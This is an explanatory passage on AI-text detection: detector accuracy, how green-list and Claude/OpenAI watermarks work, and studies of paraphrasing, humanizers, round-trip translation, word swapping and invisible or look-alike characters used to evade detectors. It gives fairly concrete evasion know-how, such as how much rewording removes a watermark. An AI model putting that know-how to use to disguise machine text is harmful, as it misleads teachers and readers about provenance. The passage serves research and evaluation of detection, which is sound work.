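All five detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on new texts from the same collection as their training data, but they did worse on other material. One trained on a mixed collection of ChatGPT answers scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, whichever model had written them.

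A teacher can also ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text, as *Granta* did with its prizewinning story, but this works less well. The best chatbot in the comparison, GPT-4o mini, had an AUROC of 0.91 on the forum answers, against more than 0.99 for the best trained network. Another model, Mistral, did no better than guessing on answers it had written itself.

### How a watermark test works

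A watermark is a pattern that the provider adds to the text, so it doesn't depend on the model's usual style. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple kind. Before each word, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green words a little, so that the model chooses them more often. The lists change from word to word, so a word that is green after "roof" may be red after "pool".

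Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists later and count the green words, without needing the model. If each green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a text by someone who doesn't know the key should contain about γT green words out of T. With G green words, the test is

> z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the surplus of green words over the expected number, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, a typical size for a surplus that arises by chance. Here is an invented case with γ = 0.25, counting each word as one token:

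| Text | Words | Green | Expected | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked original | 200 | 100 | 50 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Paraphrase | 200 | 65 | 50 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Longer paraphrase | 800 | 260 | 200 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

A common rule is to report a watermark when z is above 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 texts without one. The original is well above 4. The short paraphrase, with 32.5% of its words green, is below 4, and about 7 in 1,000 unmarked texts would score as high by chance. The longer paraphrase has the same share of green words but is above 4, because four times as many words produce four times the surplus of green words but only twice the standard deviation, so z doubles.

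The 32.5% follows from how much of the original wording survives. Suppose each word's green list depends only on the word before it. A word then keeps its colour only if the paraphrase also keeps the word before it. If 30% of the words meet that condition, half of those are green, as in the original, and a quarter of the other 70% are green by chance, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.325. At that rate, a checker needs about 530 words for z to reach 4, compared with 48 words of the original.

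A watermark can still be detected after heavy paraphrasing if the text is long enough. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) had people heavily paraphrase watermarked text. The watermark became detectable after 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, because paraphrases tend to keep some short runs of the original words. If none survived, the share of "green" tokens, which the watermark favors, would be 25%, the same as in unwatermarked text, and the watermark would be undetectable at any length.

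The formula is only an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores produce more false positives than the theory predicts. Repetition is one cause, since a newsletter that mentions "the council" twenty times repeats the same colours twenty times. A careful tester counts each repeated pair once and sets the threshold by running the test on human-written texts.

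### Watermarks in use

Watermarks were mostly a research topic for several years, but the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and about 190 organizations have signed a code of practice on how to do it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in Gemini. When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, that number is computed from the key and the preceding few words, so someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the numbers. This method doesn't favour a green list, but as with green words, the evidence grows with the length of the text.

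A watermark can only be placed where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so a passage full of names and figures contains less of the watermark than a reflective essay. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will.

Paraphrasing can also add a watermark. If the Harlow Bridge newsletter's writer has Claude reword his paragraph, Claude chooses most of the words, so the paragraph may carry the watermark even though he gathered all the facts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark can appear even when Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated a person's text, though Anthropic says proofreading alone may change too few words to register. A positive test shows that Claude was probably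 involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

Suppose a student has Gemini write an essay and Claude reword it. Claude's mark replaces most of Gemini's. A teacher who tests only for Gemini's mark may find nothing, but that doesn't show that a person wrote the essay. The teacher may not be able to test for Claude's mark, because Anthropic still limits who can use its detection service, though it plans to widen access.

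Even a shared key wouldn't make the marks compatible, because the test depends on tokens and models split words into tokens differently. Some treat "watermark" as one token, while others break it into two or three. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a watermark that uses the bytes in which computers store text, which are the same for every model. If providers adopted it with a common key, a paraphrase by any of their models would carry the mark again, and one test would find it. But people could still avoid it by using a model whose provider didn't take part or by rewording the text by hand.

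### Paraphrasing attacks since 2023

In 2023 Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and showed that its output evaded watermark tests, predictability scores and trained classifiers. Sadasivan and colleagues used recursive paraphrasing, in which a model rewords its own paraphrase several times, and proved a theorem about the limits of detection. These results changed how researchers judged detectors, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on untouched text might do little better than guessing after a paraphrase.

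Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which a provider stores everything its model writes and searches it for passages with the same meaning as a suspicious text. This catches many paraphrases that a watermark test would miss, but the provider has to keep customers' text, and only the provider can do the search.

Essays also lost much of their content when Zheng and colleagues put them through a paraphrasing model five times. A student who hands in such a text may avoid detection but still fail the assignment.

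### Five kinds of text and eleven detectors

The early attacks all started with machine-written text, but people also have models reword human text. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, tested both. They collected 16,233 human-written texts from earlier research and prepared five kinds of text:

- the human originals;
- text written by a model;
- human paraphrases of the human originals;
- a model's paraphrases of the human originals;
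- a model's paraphrases of the model-written text, reworded once or three times.

They tried eleven detectors, none of them commercial. Four were purpose-built research tools and seven were chatbots with instructions to act as detectors. The detectors either scored a single sentence or had to say which of two sentences was the more machine-made. Most did little better than guessing, even on sentences straight from a model. The best, RADAR, had these AUROCs:

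| Texts to tell apart | Two sentences together | One sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine-written | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Human and machine-written, reworded three times | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Human text reworded by people and by a model | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Human text and machine text, both reworded by a model | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Machine text reworded once and three times | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Rewording the text three times made no difference to RADAR's performance, probably because its developers had trained it against a paraphraser. The same rewording lowered the AUROC of FastDetectGPT, which scores how predictable text is, from 0.79 to 0.61 on sentence pairs. Even RADAR would be of little use for accusing anyone, because at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 14% of the three-times-reworded text in sentence pairs and 6% in single sentences.

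Zha and colleagues call rewording machine text "plagiarism evasion" and rewording human text "authorship obfuscation". Both labels are confusing, because a student can reword a chatbot's essay without copying anyone's article, and nobody in the experiment tried to identify a writer. Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors can identify plagiarism evasion but fail on authorship obfuscation. One detector could still tell reworded machine sentences from human ones, but no detector could reliably tell whether a sentence reworded by a model was originally written by a person or a model.

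A model chose the wording in both cases, so that second result is a failure only if the detector is supposed to identify whose ideas the sentences contain.

### When rewording makes a text easier to detect

Rewording can make machine-written text easier to detect. Baidya and colleagues took 200 machine-written answers from each of two collections and had a small model reword them lightly, then rewrite the result heavily to remove signs of machine writing. They scored each version with the five networks they had trained on ChatGPT's answers, which gave ten combinations of network and collection.

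Light rewording raised the AUROC in nine of the ten cases. The paper reports a rise "without exception", but one network's AUROC on one collection fell from 0.990 to 0.951. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC in eight of the ten cases compared with the untouched text, usually to between 0.86 and 0.96. At a fixed cut-off, the most vulnerable network caught 67.5% of the answers, down from 99.5%.

The paraphraser seems to have added its own patterns to those already in the text. It was a small model, and its writing was probably easier to recognize than a leading chatbot's. The sample was also modest, at two hundred answers per collection. Still, someone who asks a weak model for a quick rewording may only make a text look more machine-made.

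### Commercial detectors and humanizers

Universities mostly buy detectors from companies, which update them often and don't disclose how they work. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one on 1,992 passages of news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. People wrote some of the passages, and four leading models of the time wrote the others.

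Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed machine text on medium and long passages, and it made only slightly more mistakes on short ones. The free detector flagged up to 78% of the human texts in one genre. When the researchers ran the machine passages through a humanizer, Pangram still caught nearly all of them, but the other two companies' detectors became unreliable. The researchers recommend first setting a limit on the share of human texts wrongly flagged, such as 0.5%, then comparing how much machine text each detector catches within that limit. Only Pangram met the 0.5% limit without missing much machine text.

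Masrour, Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE* (2025) and found that many existing detectors missed their output. They then trained their own detector on altered text, and it caught humanized text while keeping false alarms low. Pangram stands to gain from that result, but Jabarian and Imas, who declared no conflict of interest, found much the same.

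A later test at the University of Notre Dame found the opposite. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. They had a model produce three versions of each abstract. It improved the prose of the abstract for the lightest version, improved the prose after reading the whole paper for the second, and wrote a new abstract from the paper alone for the third. They scored the originals and the model's versions with GPTZero and Pangram 3.2, then ran them all through a commercial humanizer and scored them again.

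| Share flagged | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Lightest rewrite, 2013–2015 | 64% | 38% |
| Lightest rewrite, 2023–2025 | 80% | 49% |
| New abstract from the paper, 2023–2025 | 97% | 85% |
| All rewrites after the humanizer, 2023–2025 | 3% | 4% |

The detectors were good at recognizing a model's wording until the humanizer changed it. Checking with a second detector wouldn't have helped, because the two detectors' scores agreed fairly well before the change but were almost unrelated afterward.

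Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Suppose 20 students in a class have a model polish their own essays, which the rules allow, and 10 have it write the whole essay and then use a humanizer. At Pangram's rates on the recent abstracts, 16 of the honest students would be flagged, and probably none of the others. Real essays could give different rates. The lightest rewrite went beyond correcting grammar, since the instructions were to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which some universities wouldn't allow.

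The detectors also flagged recent originals in theology far more often than in chemistry (27% against 2% for Pangram), which the researchers linked to long words and academic vocabulary. But theologians used long words in 2013 as well, and neither detector flagged any abstract from that period. So many of the recent flags may be correct, and theologians may use chatbots for their prose more than chemists do. The researchers couldn't check this because nobody recorded how the abstracts were written.

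In another test, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026, *Who Can You Hide Behind?*) found that a commercial detector's average score for 991 machine-written texts fell from 67.9% to 11.2% after deliberate rewriting. They didn't check whether the rewriting preserved the meaning.

Epoch AI, a research institute, got less dramatic results when it tested newer versions of the three companies' detectors. The Decoder reports that they were almost perfect on plain machine text, but missed 13% on average when a model was imitating a particular author's style, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. The detectors still caught most of the text, so telling a model to write differently doesn't always work as well as using a product built to evade detection.

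### What humanizers do to the facts

A user needs a humanizer to keep the facts in a text intact as well as get it past a detector. *Humanized but Still True?* checked the numbers, dates, names and quotations in the output of 11 commercial humanizers. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that had any. Two AI systems, not people, checked the software that counted these changes, and they found few errors.

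Humanizers that altered more details weren't clearly better at fooling detectors. The correlation between accuracy and evasion was −0.46, but the uncertainty range ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no relationship. Users therefore can't assume that a more accurate humanizer will be worse at disguising text.

One freely available humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in American government texts. But it reworded 67% to 78% of the passages in quotation marks, although its instructions prohibited this. For example, a student's essay might quote the Harlow Bridge council as saying it "would reopen the pool if a private operator came forward", and the humanizer might change this to a promise "to welcome any company willing to run the baths". A teacher could find the false quotation with a web search, and it would be misconduct even at a university that allowed AI writing.

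### Why the results disagree

The studies tested very different kinds of paraphrasing. For a casual paraphrase, someone asks a model to say the same thing in other words, and the model writes in its usual style. A humanizer targets the features that detectors look for, so we can't infer much about one from results on the other. The studies also use "light" and "heavy" inconsistently. Baidya and colleagues had a small model lightly reword machine text, which made the text easier to detect. The lightest rewriting in the Notre Dame study started with abstracts that people may have written, and it made them look more like machine text.

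Detection also depends on whether the detector's developers have seen that kind of rewording. Pangram detected text from one humanizer in 2025, after its staff had trained it on such tools, and failed against another in 2026. The two studies used different humanizers and different versions of Pangram, so they don't show that detection got worse in general. Notre Dame tested version 3.2, but a report dated 7 November 2026 and printed in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) comes from version 4.1. The newer version may recognize the humanizer that beat the old one, and the humanizer may have changed as well. The business school Chicago Booth reports that its researchers Jabarian and Imas expect a "technical arms race" and recommend regular audits.

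Any test has less evidence in a short text. A single sentence might have 20 words, and with a quarter of the vocabulary green, a z above 4 would take 13 green words where chance would give five. Tests based on style have the same problem, since one unusual word can change the perplexity of a sentence but hardly affects that of a chapter. The single sentences in PADBen are therefore harder to classify than essays, and its results are a poor guide to how a university's detector would do on 2,000 words. They are more relevant to reviews and social media posts.

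Test results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Jabarian and Imas used texts written either by people or by machines, so each flag was either right or wrong. Karr and colleagues tested rewrites in which the model had chosen the words but a researcher had probably supplied the ideas, which is the kind of text most real disputes are about. They therefore counted the same flagged rewrite as a successful detection in one comparison and as a risk to an honest writer in another.

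Documents that mix authors are harder still to classify. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes a French article from 2024 that openly printed passages by ChatGPT alongside a person's writing. Pangram 4.1 rated the whole file 93% human, and some of the passages credited to ChatGPT were in segments that it marked as human with high confidence. In another trial, unaltered sentences changed category when the text around them changed. Some effect like this is unavoidable when a detector scores a passage as a whole, so a label on one sentence is poor evidence of who wrote that sentence. The French article is a single example and doesn't give an error rate.

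### A text reworded ten times

Suppose a model rewords the Harlow Bridge newsletter, another model rewords the result, and so on for ten rounds. This raises the question of whether the newsletter's writer is still the author of the tenth version. In 2023 Tripto and colleagues compared this kind of case to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals remain.

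He wrote little of the wording in the tenth version. The first paraphraser replaced nearly every five-word string in the original, and the next nine rounds probably removed most of the rest. A detector that flagged the tenth version would be correct that a model produced most of its words, and a university that counts the share of tokens from a model would call the text AI-generated at almost any threshold.

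The content changes more slowly. Zha and colleagues had a model reword 100 human texts ten times and measured how far the meaning had moved from the original (0 means no change). The distance was 0.085 after two rounds and 0.134 after ten. In a separate test, a different model wrote a new text to match the meaning of a human one, and the distance was 0.195. Ten rewordings may therefore leave a text closer to its original than one new text written to match its meaning, though the two tests used different models.

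An average like this can hide changes in individual facts. If each rewording had a 5% chance of altering any given fact, a single fact would survive ten rounds about 60% of the time, and all eight facts in the newsletter paragraph would survive less than 2% of the time. The true rate is unknown and probably varies with the model, but errors accumulate because each round after the first rewrites the previous output, not the original.

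So the newsletter's writer is still the source of whatever remains of his account, and publishing the tenth version without crediting him is as much plagiarism as publishing the first. But if one of the rewordings added a leaking boiler to the pool, he isn't the author of that claim. The models can't be held responsible for it, so the person who ordered the rewordings and published the result is, even if that person never read the intermediate versions.

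A person can also rewrite a machine's draft by hand until none of the original phrases are left. This would remove any watermark, and Anthropic says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. If a student does this, a teacher grading the prose has little reason to object, because the student wrote every sentence, but a teacher grading the argument may have good reason to if the argument is still the machine's.

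## Translation, hand editing and other cheap methods compared with paraphrasing

Writers have other ways to disguise a text besides using a chatbot, such as rewriting it by hand, and several are free. How much difference paraphrasing with language models has made depends on how well these other methods already worked.

### What each method changes

Character tricks replace ordinary letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, or add characters that take up no space on the page. The text looks the same to a reader, but software processes a different string of symbols.

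Word swapping replaces single words with synonyms and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. "Attendance had been falling for years, mind you" might become "Turnout had been declining for years, mind you". The sentence keeps its length, its comma and the "mind you".

Hand editing can change any part of a text, but a person in a hurry mostly swaps a few words and moves a few phrases. This amounts to word swapping by someone who understands the context. A patient person can rewrite the whole text, which is paraphrasing by hand.

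Round-trip translation rewords nearly every sentence, but the user doesn't choose the new words. The sentences usually stay in their original order because the software translates the text from beginning to end.

One-way translation of a foreign source changes the language but keeps almost everything else. Suppose a French newspaper publishes an article about the Harlow Bridge pool, and a student hands in an English translation as her own work. A text matcher with only English sources would not have the original to compare it with, though the facts, their order and any quotations would still come from the newspaper. Students who draft their own essays in Polish and translate them with software use the same technique without copying anyone.

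Mixing texts combines passages by different writers, or words chosen by different models. An essay might take one paragraph from the newsletter, one from a regional newspaper and one from a chatbot. Each paragraph keeps its wording, so mixing mainly changes the average over the whole essay.

A paid ghostwriter writes a new text instead of altering an existing one, so the only false thing about it is that the customer is named as its author.

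### Fourteen detectors in 2023

An early comparison put hand editing, translation and paraphrasing through the same tests. Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, tried 14 AI-text detectors on 54 documents. Nine researchers each supplied six:

- a text they had written in English;
- a text they had written in another language, such as Bosnian or Latvian, which software translated into English;
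- two texts by ChatGPT;
- a third ChatGPT text, in which they swapped some words for synonyms or reordered parts of sentences;
- a fourth ChatGPT text, which a commercial paraphrasing tool rewrote.

None of the human texts had ever been online, so no model could have seen them in training. The table gives the share of verdicts that were clearly right and the share that were wrong or leaned the wrong way. The rest were undecided or leaned the right way.

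| Document | Clearly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human, written in English | 94% | 2% |
| Human, translated into English | 69% | 11% |
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 66% | 21% |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% | 52% |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by software | 15% | 71% |

A few minutes of hand editing got about half of the machine texts past the detectors, and paraphrasing got more of them through. Turnitin, which did best overall, detected all 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts but missed four of the nine edited ones and six of the nine paraphrased ones. Another tool labeled all 54 documents human, so it was correct only on the human-written ones.

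The results for translated documents matter most to honest writers. Detectors gave 3 wrong verdicts out of 126 on human texts written without translation software, and 14 out of 126 when the writer had used it. GPTZero made nine of those 17 errors. A student who writes in Bosnian and translates the text with software decides the ideas and their order, but the English wording comes from the software, and some detectors react to that.

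Each category had only nine documents, and both ChatGPT and the detectors have changed a lot since early 2023. The ranking of paraphrasing above hand editing also depends on how much the researchers edited. They aimed to imitate a student making quick changes, and a longer edit would probably have fooled more tools.

### Six automatic methods and thirteen detectors

Zheng and colleagues timed six methods and measured how well each one fooled detectors. Three methods paraphrased the text, two swapped words, and one mixed models by having four of them take turns supplying words. The researchers didn't test translation, hand editing or character tricks.

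The results below are AUROCs for news articles. Binoculars uses two language models to score how predictable a text is. The other two detectors are trained networks, and the ChatGPT Detector was trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions.

| Method | Binoculars | ChatGPT Detector | LM Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing model, once | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing model, five times | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
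| Rewriting by a chat model | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Word swapping guided by a detector trained on similar texts | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| The same, with training on different texts | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Word swapping, one word at a time | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mixing four models' words | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Ordinary paraphrasing had almost no effect here, and made the ChatGPT Detector slightly more accurate. Guided word swapping was the most effective method against Binoculars, but only when the user had already collected plenty of similar texts to train on, a condition Zheng and colleagues consider unrealistic. Without those texts, the effect disappeared.

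The 0.00 for mixing (0.004 before rounding) means that the ChatGPT Detector rated the human article as more machine-like in nearly every pair. Reversing its scores would give an almost perfect detector for mixed texts, but a teacher who doesn't know how an essay was written wouldn't know whether to reverse them.

No detector in the table was reliable on every subject either. The methods barely affected the LM Detector on news, but on humanities texts a single pass of the paraphrasing model cut its AUROC from 0.96 to 0.72. The same pass raised Binoculars' AUROC on those texts from 0.89 to 0.91.

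The methods that evaded Binoculars also damaged the prose most, which is largely why none of the six was best overall. The perplexity of the news articles rose from 18 to 92 after guided word swapping and to 41 after mixing, but only to 20 after a chat model rewrote them.

When Zheng and colleagues trained two detectors on texts altered by one method, the other methods generally worked against them about as well as before. A company that has trained its detector on paraphrases therefore can't assume it will also recognize word swapping.

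Disguising a text can also hide which model wrote it. Paraphrasing the news articles once hardly affected whether they were detected as machine-written, but it made it much harder for the LM Detector to name the right model. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Rao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) compared translation with word swapping, using 500 English texts and a classifier trained to choose among eight models. Round-trip translation through French cut the classifier's accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while automatic word swapping cut it by 1 to 9. Translation did more damage except on texts by GPT-4, where word swapping did slightly more. The classifier kept most of its accuracy under both methods.

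### Altering the human texts too

Most studies of evasion alter only the machine texts and compare them with untouched human ones, which is misleading if honest people alter their texts too. For example, a detector might give human essays an average score of 20 and machine essays 60, and translation might raise these to 70 and 75. A researcher who translated only the machine essays would compare 75 with 20 and conclude that translation makes cheating easier to detect. But a teacher whose students all use translation software would have to tell human from machine essays when their average scores differ by only 5 points.

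*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, October 2026) tested nine detectors on two collections of English texts, RAID and DetectRL, applying the same changes to the human and machine texts. Each detector's cut-off was set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser, had an AUROC of 0.921 on unaltered DetectRL texts. Round-trip translation of the machine texts alone raised this to 0.956, but translating the human texts as well lowered it to 0.554, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

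RADAR's performance collapsed after translation because its false alarms rose from 1% of the human texts to 37%, while the share of machine texts it flagged barely changed, from 41% to 43%. Before translation, a flag was about 41 times as likely on a machine text as on a human one. Afterward it was only 1.2 times as likely, which made it almost worthless as evidence.

The right figure for a class depends on how many of its honest students translate their essays. If only cheats translate, the one-sided figure applies, because the honest essays stay untouched. If one honest student in five translates, RADAR would flag about 8% of the honest essays instead of 1%. Honest students usually translate once, from their own language into English, so the round trip only approximates their case. The wrong verdicts in the 2023 test suggest that a single translation causes a milder version of the same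 problem.

Across both collections, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration seemed to improve the AUROC when Shill and Nandi altered only the machine texts. None of these improvements remained significant when they altered the human texts too.

### Word swapping and paraphrasing in the two-sided test

The table shows what Binoculars flagged at the 1% cut-off. Paraphrasing was a single pass by DIPPER, the model that alarmed researchers in 2023.

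| Change | RAID, machine texts | RAID, human texts | DetectRL, machine texts | DetectRL, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Paraphrasing | 68% | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Word swapping | 30% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Round-trip translation | not included | not included | 9% | 0% |

Paraphrasing barely protected the machine texts, and it made human texts much more likely to be wrongly flagged as machine-written. DIPPER seems to replace the original writer's habits with its own, which look like a machine's. On RAID, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 when DIPPER reworded only the machine texts, although the detector caught fewer of them at the fixed cut-off. When DIPPER reworded the human texts too, the AUROC was 0.81.

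Word swapping has the opposite effect. A synonym is usually a less likely word than the one it replaces. Swapping about a fifth of the words in RAID's documents therefore made both human and machine texts look more human to Binoculars, but the machine texts shifted more. Scores from RADAR and another trained network hardly changed, since these detectors rely less on how probable each word is. The swapped texts were also closer in meaning to the originals than DIPPER's paraphrases were, with a similarity of 0.92 against 0.87.

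These results seem to contradict the 2023 test, in which paraphrasing got past more detectors than hand editing did. The paraphrasers and detectors were different, and Binoculars is newer than any of the 14 tools in that test. Shill and Nandi also limit their conclusion to "incidental" paraphrasing, meaning rewording by a model not built to beat current detectors. They cite other studies in which humanizers and specially trained paraphrasers defeated Binoculars.

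The model that wrote a text affected detection even more than the method used to disguise it. On unaltered texts, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. On texts from MPT, an older model without chat training, its AUROC was 0.43. That gap is about three times the drop caused by word swapping, the alteration that lowered its score most. Few students would use a model like MPT, but a study that includes many such texts will make every detector look worse.

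### Cleaning up character tricks

Character tricks had the most extreme results in the two-sided test and were the easiest to reverse. Invisible characters made one simple predictability detector flag 98% of RAID's human-written documents as machine-generated. Using software to delete characters that take up no space restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought false alarms back down to 1%.

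Look-alike letters are slightly harder to deal with, because software needs a list matching each foreign letter to the ordinary one it replaces. On RAID, a list of 47 pairs brought each detector's detection rate back to between 86% and 104% of its original level. A standard list of 1,861 entries reversed more substitutions but did more harm, altering 15% of the untampered documents and causing four of the nine detectors to flag more innocent writers.

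A swapped word can't be cleaned up in this way, because nothing in an essay that uses "turnout" shows that the draft used "attendance".

The same characters may themselves be evidence of an attempt to hide the source. Cyrillic letters inside ordinary words in an English essay need some explanation, and rewording leaves nothing so conspicuous. Invisible characters are weaker evidence, since formatting software can insert them without the writer knowing.

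### Watermarks after editing and translation

A watermark depends on particular word choices, so word swapping and translation should weaken it. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described a text watermark that OpenAI had developed but not released. It was highly accurate and held up against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but it was less robust when somebody translated the text, had another model reword it, or used a trick with inserted characters. By "paraphrasing", OpenAI evidently meant small rewordings, because it listed full rewording by a model as a weakness. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language.

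OpenAI published figures for a newer watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. According to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*), the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a false positive rate of 1%, but did substantially worse on mathematics. Detection dropped to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, and rewording or translating the text mostly removes the signal.

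The loss can be so steep because, as in text matching, one new word breaks every string that contains it. If a checker counts a word only when it and the four before it are unchanged, and somebody changes a quarter of the words at random, about 24% (0.75⁵) still count. With the green lists, which look back only one word, the share would be about 56% (0.75²). These figures come from a simplified model, not from textGrain, whose design may differ.

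Translation damages the watermark even more, because the foreign version contains none of the original English words. Some reappear when the text is translated back into English, since the same idea is often expressed in the same words. Suppose a tenth of the words reappear with the same word before them, compared with the 30% assumed earlier for a paraphrase. By the same arithmetic, 27.5% of the words would be green, compared with 25% by chance. A checker would then need about 4,800 words to reach a z of 4. That is about nine times as many as for the paraphrase, and few essays are that long.

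A model that translates a text may add its own watermark, as a model that paraphrases it may. Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry its watermark, so a student who wrote her whole essay herself in Polish and had Claude translate it would get the same result on a watermark test as one who had Claude translate ChatGPT's essay into Portuguese and back.

Few people can currently run these tests. Rijo reports that OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organizations access to its detector, because the detector can miss watermarks or raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

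### The methods against the four questions

The table includes the earlier results on stylometry, text matching and spam filters. "Tested" means a study described here or earlier measured the effect. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the method and the usual test work.

| Method | Who wrote it | What it was copied from | Whether many messages have one sender | Whether a machine wrote it |
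|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by a model | Harder to tell for most writers (tested) | Much less text matches (tested) | Harder to tell from wording (inferred) | Harder or easier, depending on the detector (tested) |
| Round-trip translation | Somewhat harder (tested) | Less text matches (inferred) | Harder, but with few versions (inferred) | Much harder for most detectors (tested) |
| One-way translation | Harder (inferred) | No match within one language (inferred) | No change if all copies use one translation (inferred) | More false alarms on human text (tested) |
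| Hand editing | Harder (tested) | Depends on the amount of editing (inferred) | Slow for large mailings (inferred) | Harder (tested) |
| Word swapping | Slightly harder (inferred) | Less text matches, but the source often still appears (tested) | Harder (inferred) | Harder for predictability scores, little change for trained networks (tested) |
| Character tricks | Little change after cleaning (inferred) | Little change after cleaning (inferred) | Little change after cleaning (inferred) | Little change after cleaning (tested) |
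| Mixing texts | Harder (inferred) | Copied passages still match (inferred) | Shared passages still match (inferred) | Depends on the detector (tested) |
| Paid ghostwriting | Earlier work by the customer may not fit (inferred) | No source if the work is new (inferred) | Expensive for large mailings (inferred) | A person did, unless the ghostwriter used a model (inferred) |

The entry for word swapping and authorship comes from Rao and colleagues, who tried to identify models rather than people. Word swapping may hide a person's style more or less well than a model's, since people have habits, such as misspellings, that models rarely have.

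Paraphrasing doesn't always defeat text matching either. Weber-Wulff and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which ChatGPT reworded the abstracts of published articles, and iThenticate still matched a large share of the reworded text. The newer copycat papers on health data scored much lower, but they came from stronger models and contained altered results.

The entries in the column on mass messages are entirely inferred. The older methods look weakest for this use. Free translation needs a different route for each version, so a service with 100 languages can produce at most 100 versions by translating a text into one other language and back. With hand editing and ghostwriting, the number of versions is limited by how much someone will pay.

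### How much do models add?

If free translation beats some detectors more easily than paraphrasing does, language models may not have made deception much easier. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Cheap ways to disguise a text existed before chatbots.
2. Those methods weakened the same tests about as much as paraphrasing does.
3. People who wanted to deceive others were already using them.
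4. Language models have therefore added little to the problem.

Cheap methods existed, but they ranged in price from free translation websites to ghostwriters who charged students about $33 per 1,000 words.

Whether the cheap methods worked as well as paraphrasing depends on the purpose. The case that they did is fairly strong for unsigned letters, because writers who tried to hide their style by hand, with no advice, halved an attribution program's accuracy. GPT-4 also cut a verifier's scores considerably, but the studies used different writers and measures, so we can't tell from them which method is better. For evading AI-text detection, translation and word swapping beat a single pass of DIPPER in the October 2026 test. Hiding AI text is a largely new problem, though, because students had no machine-written essays to hide until models could write decent ones.

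The first thing the argument leaves out is fluency. Word swapping may get a text past a detector, but a teacher who reads "savvy lattices" in an essay on power grids can tell something is wrong without one. This objection is weaker for translation. Neural translation has been fairly fluent for years, so someone who needed only one readable, disguised version of a text could often get it from a translation website.

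Language models have a clearer advantage in producing many versions of a text. A spammer's template with five gaps and four phrases for each gives 4⁵, or 1,024, versions, but they all share the text between the gaps, which a filter can use to group them. A model can reword that shared text as well. This advantage matters only to people who need many versions, so it doesn't help a student who hands in one essay.

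The argument also assumes that anyone who wanted to deceive others had the skill or the money to do it. A student who could reword an economics essay well by hand might as well have written her own, and one who couldn't had to pay a ghostwriter. Chatbots removed most of the price and the need for a human accomplice. The claim that people were already using the old methods holds only if the $33 price, the poor English and the fear of blackmail deterred hardly any students. That seems unlikely, although ghostwriters did offer far more work than students asked for.

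The benefit of a language model should therefore be measured against what the same person would have used otherwise. A spammer would have used a template, so the model adds variety. A student with weak English and no money would have used synonym software, so the model gives them an essay that reads like a competent one. The nurse who reports her hospital gains the least, because she writes well and has only one letter to disguise. Spending an hour rewriting it herself might hide her style about as well.

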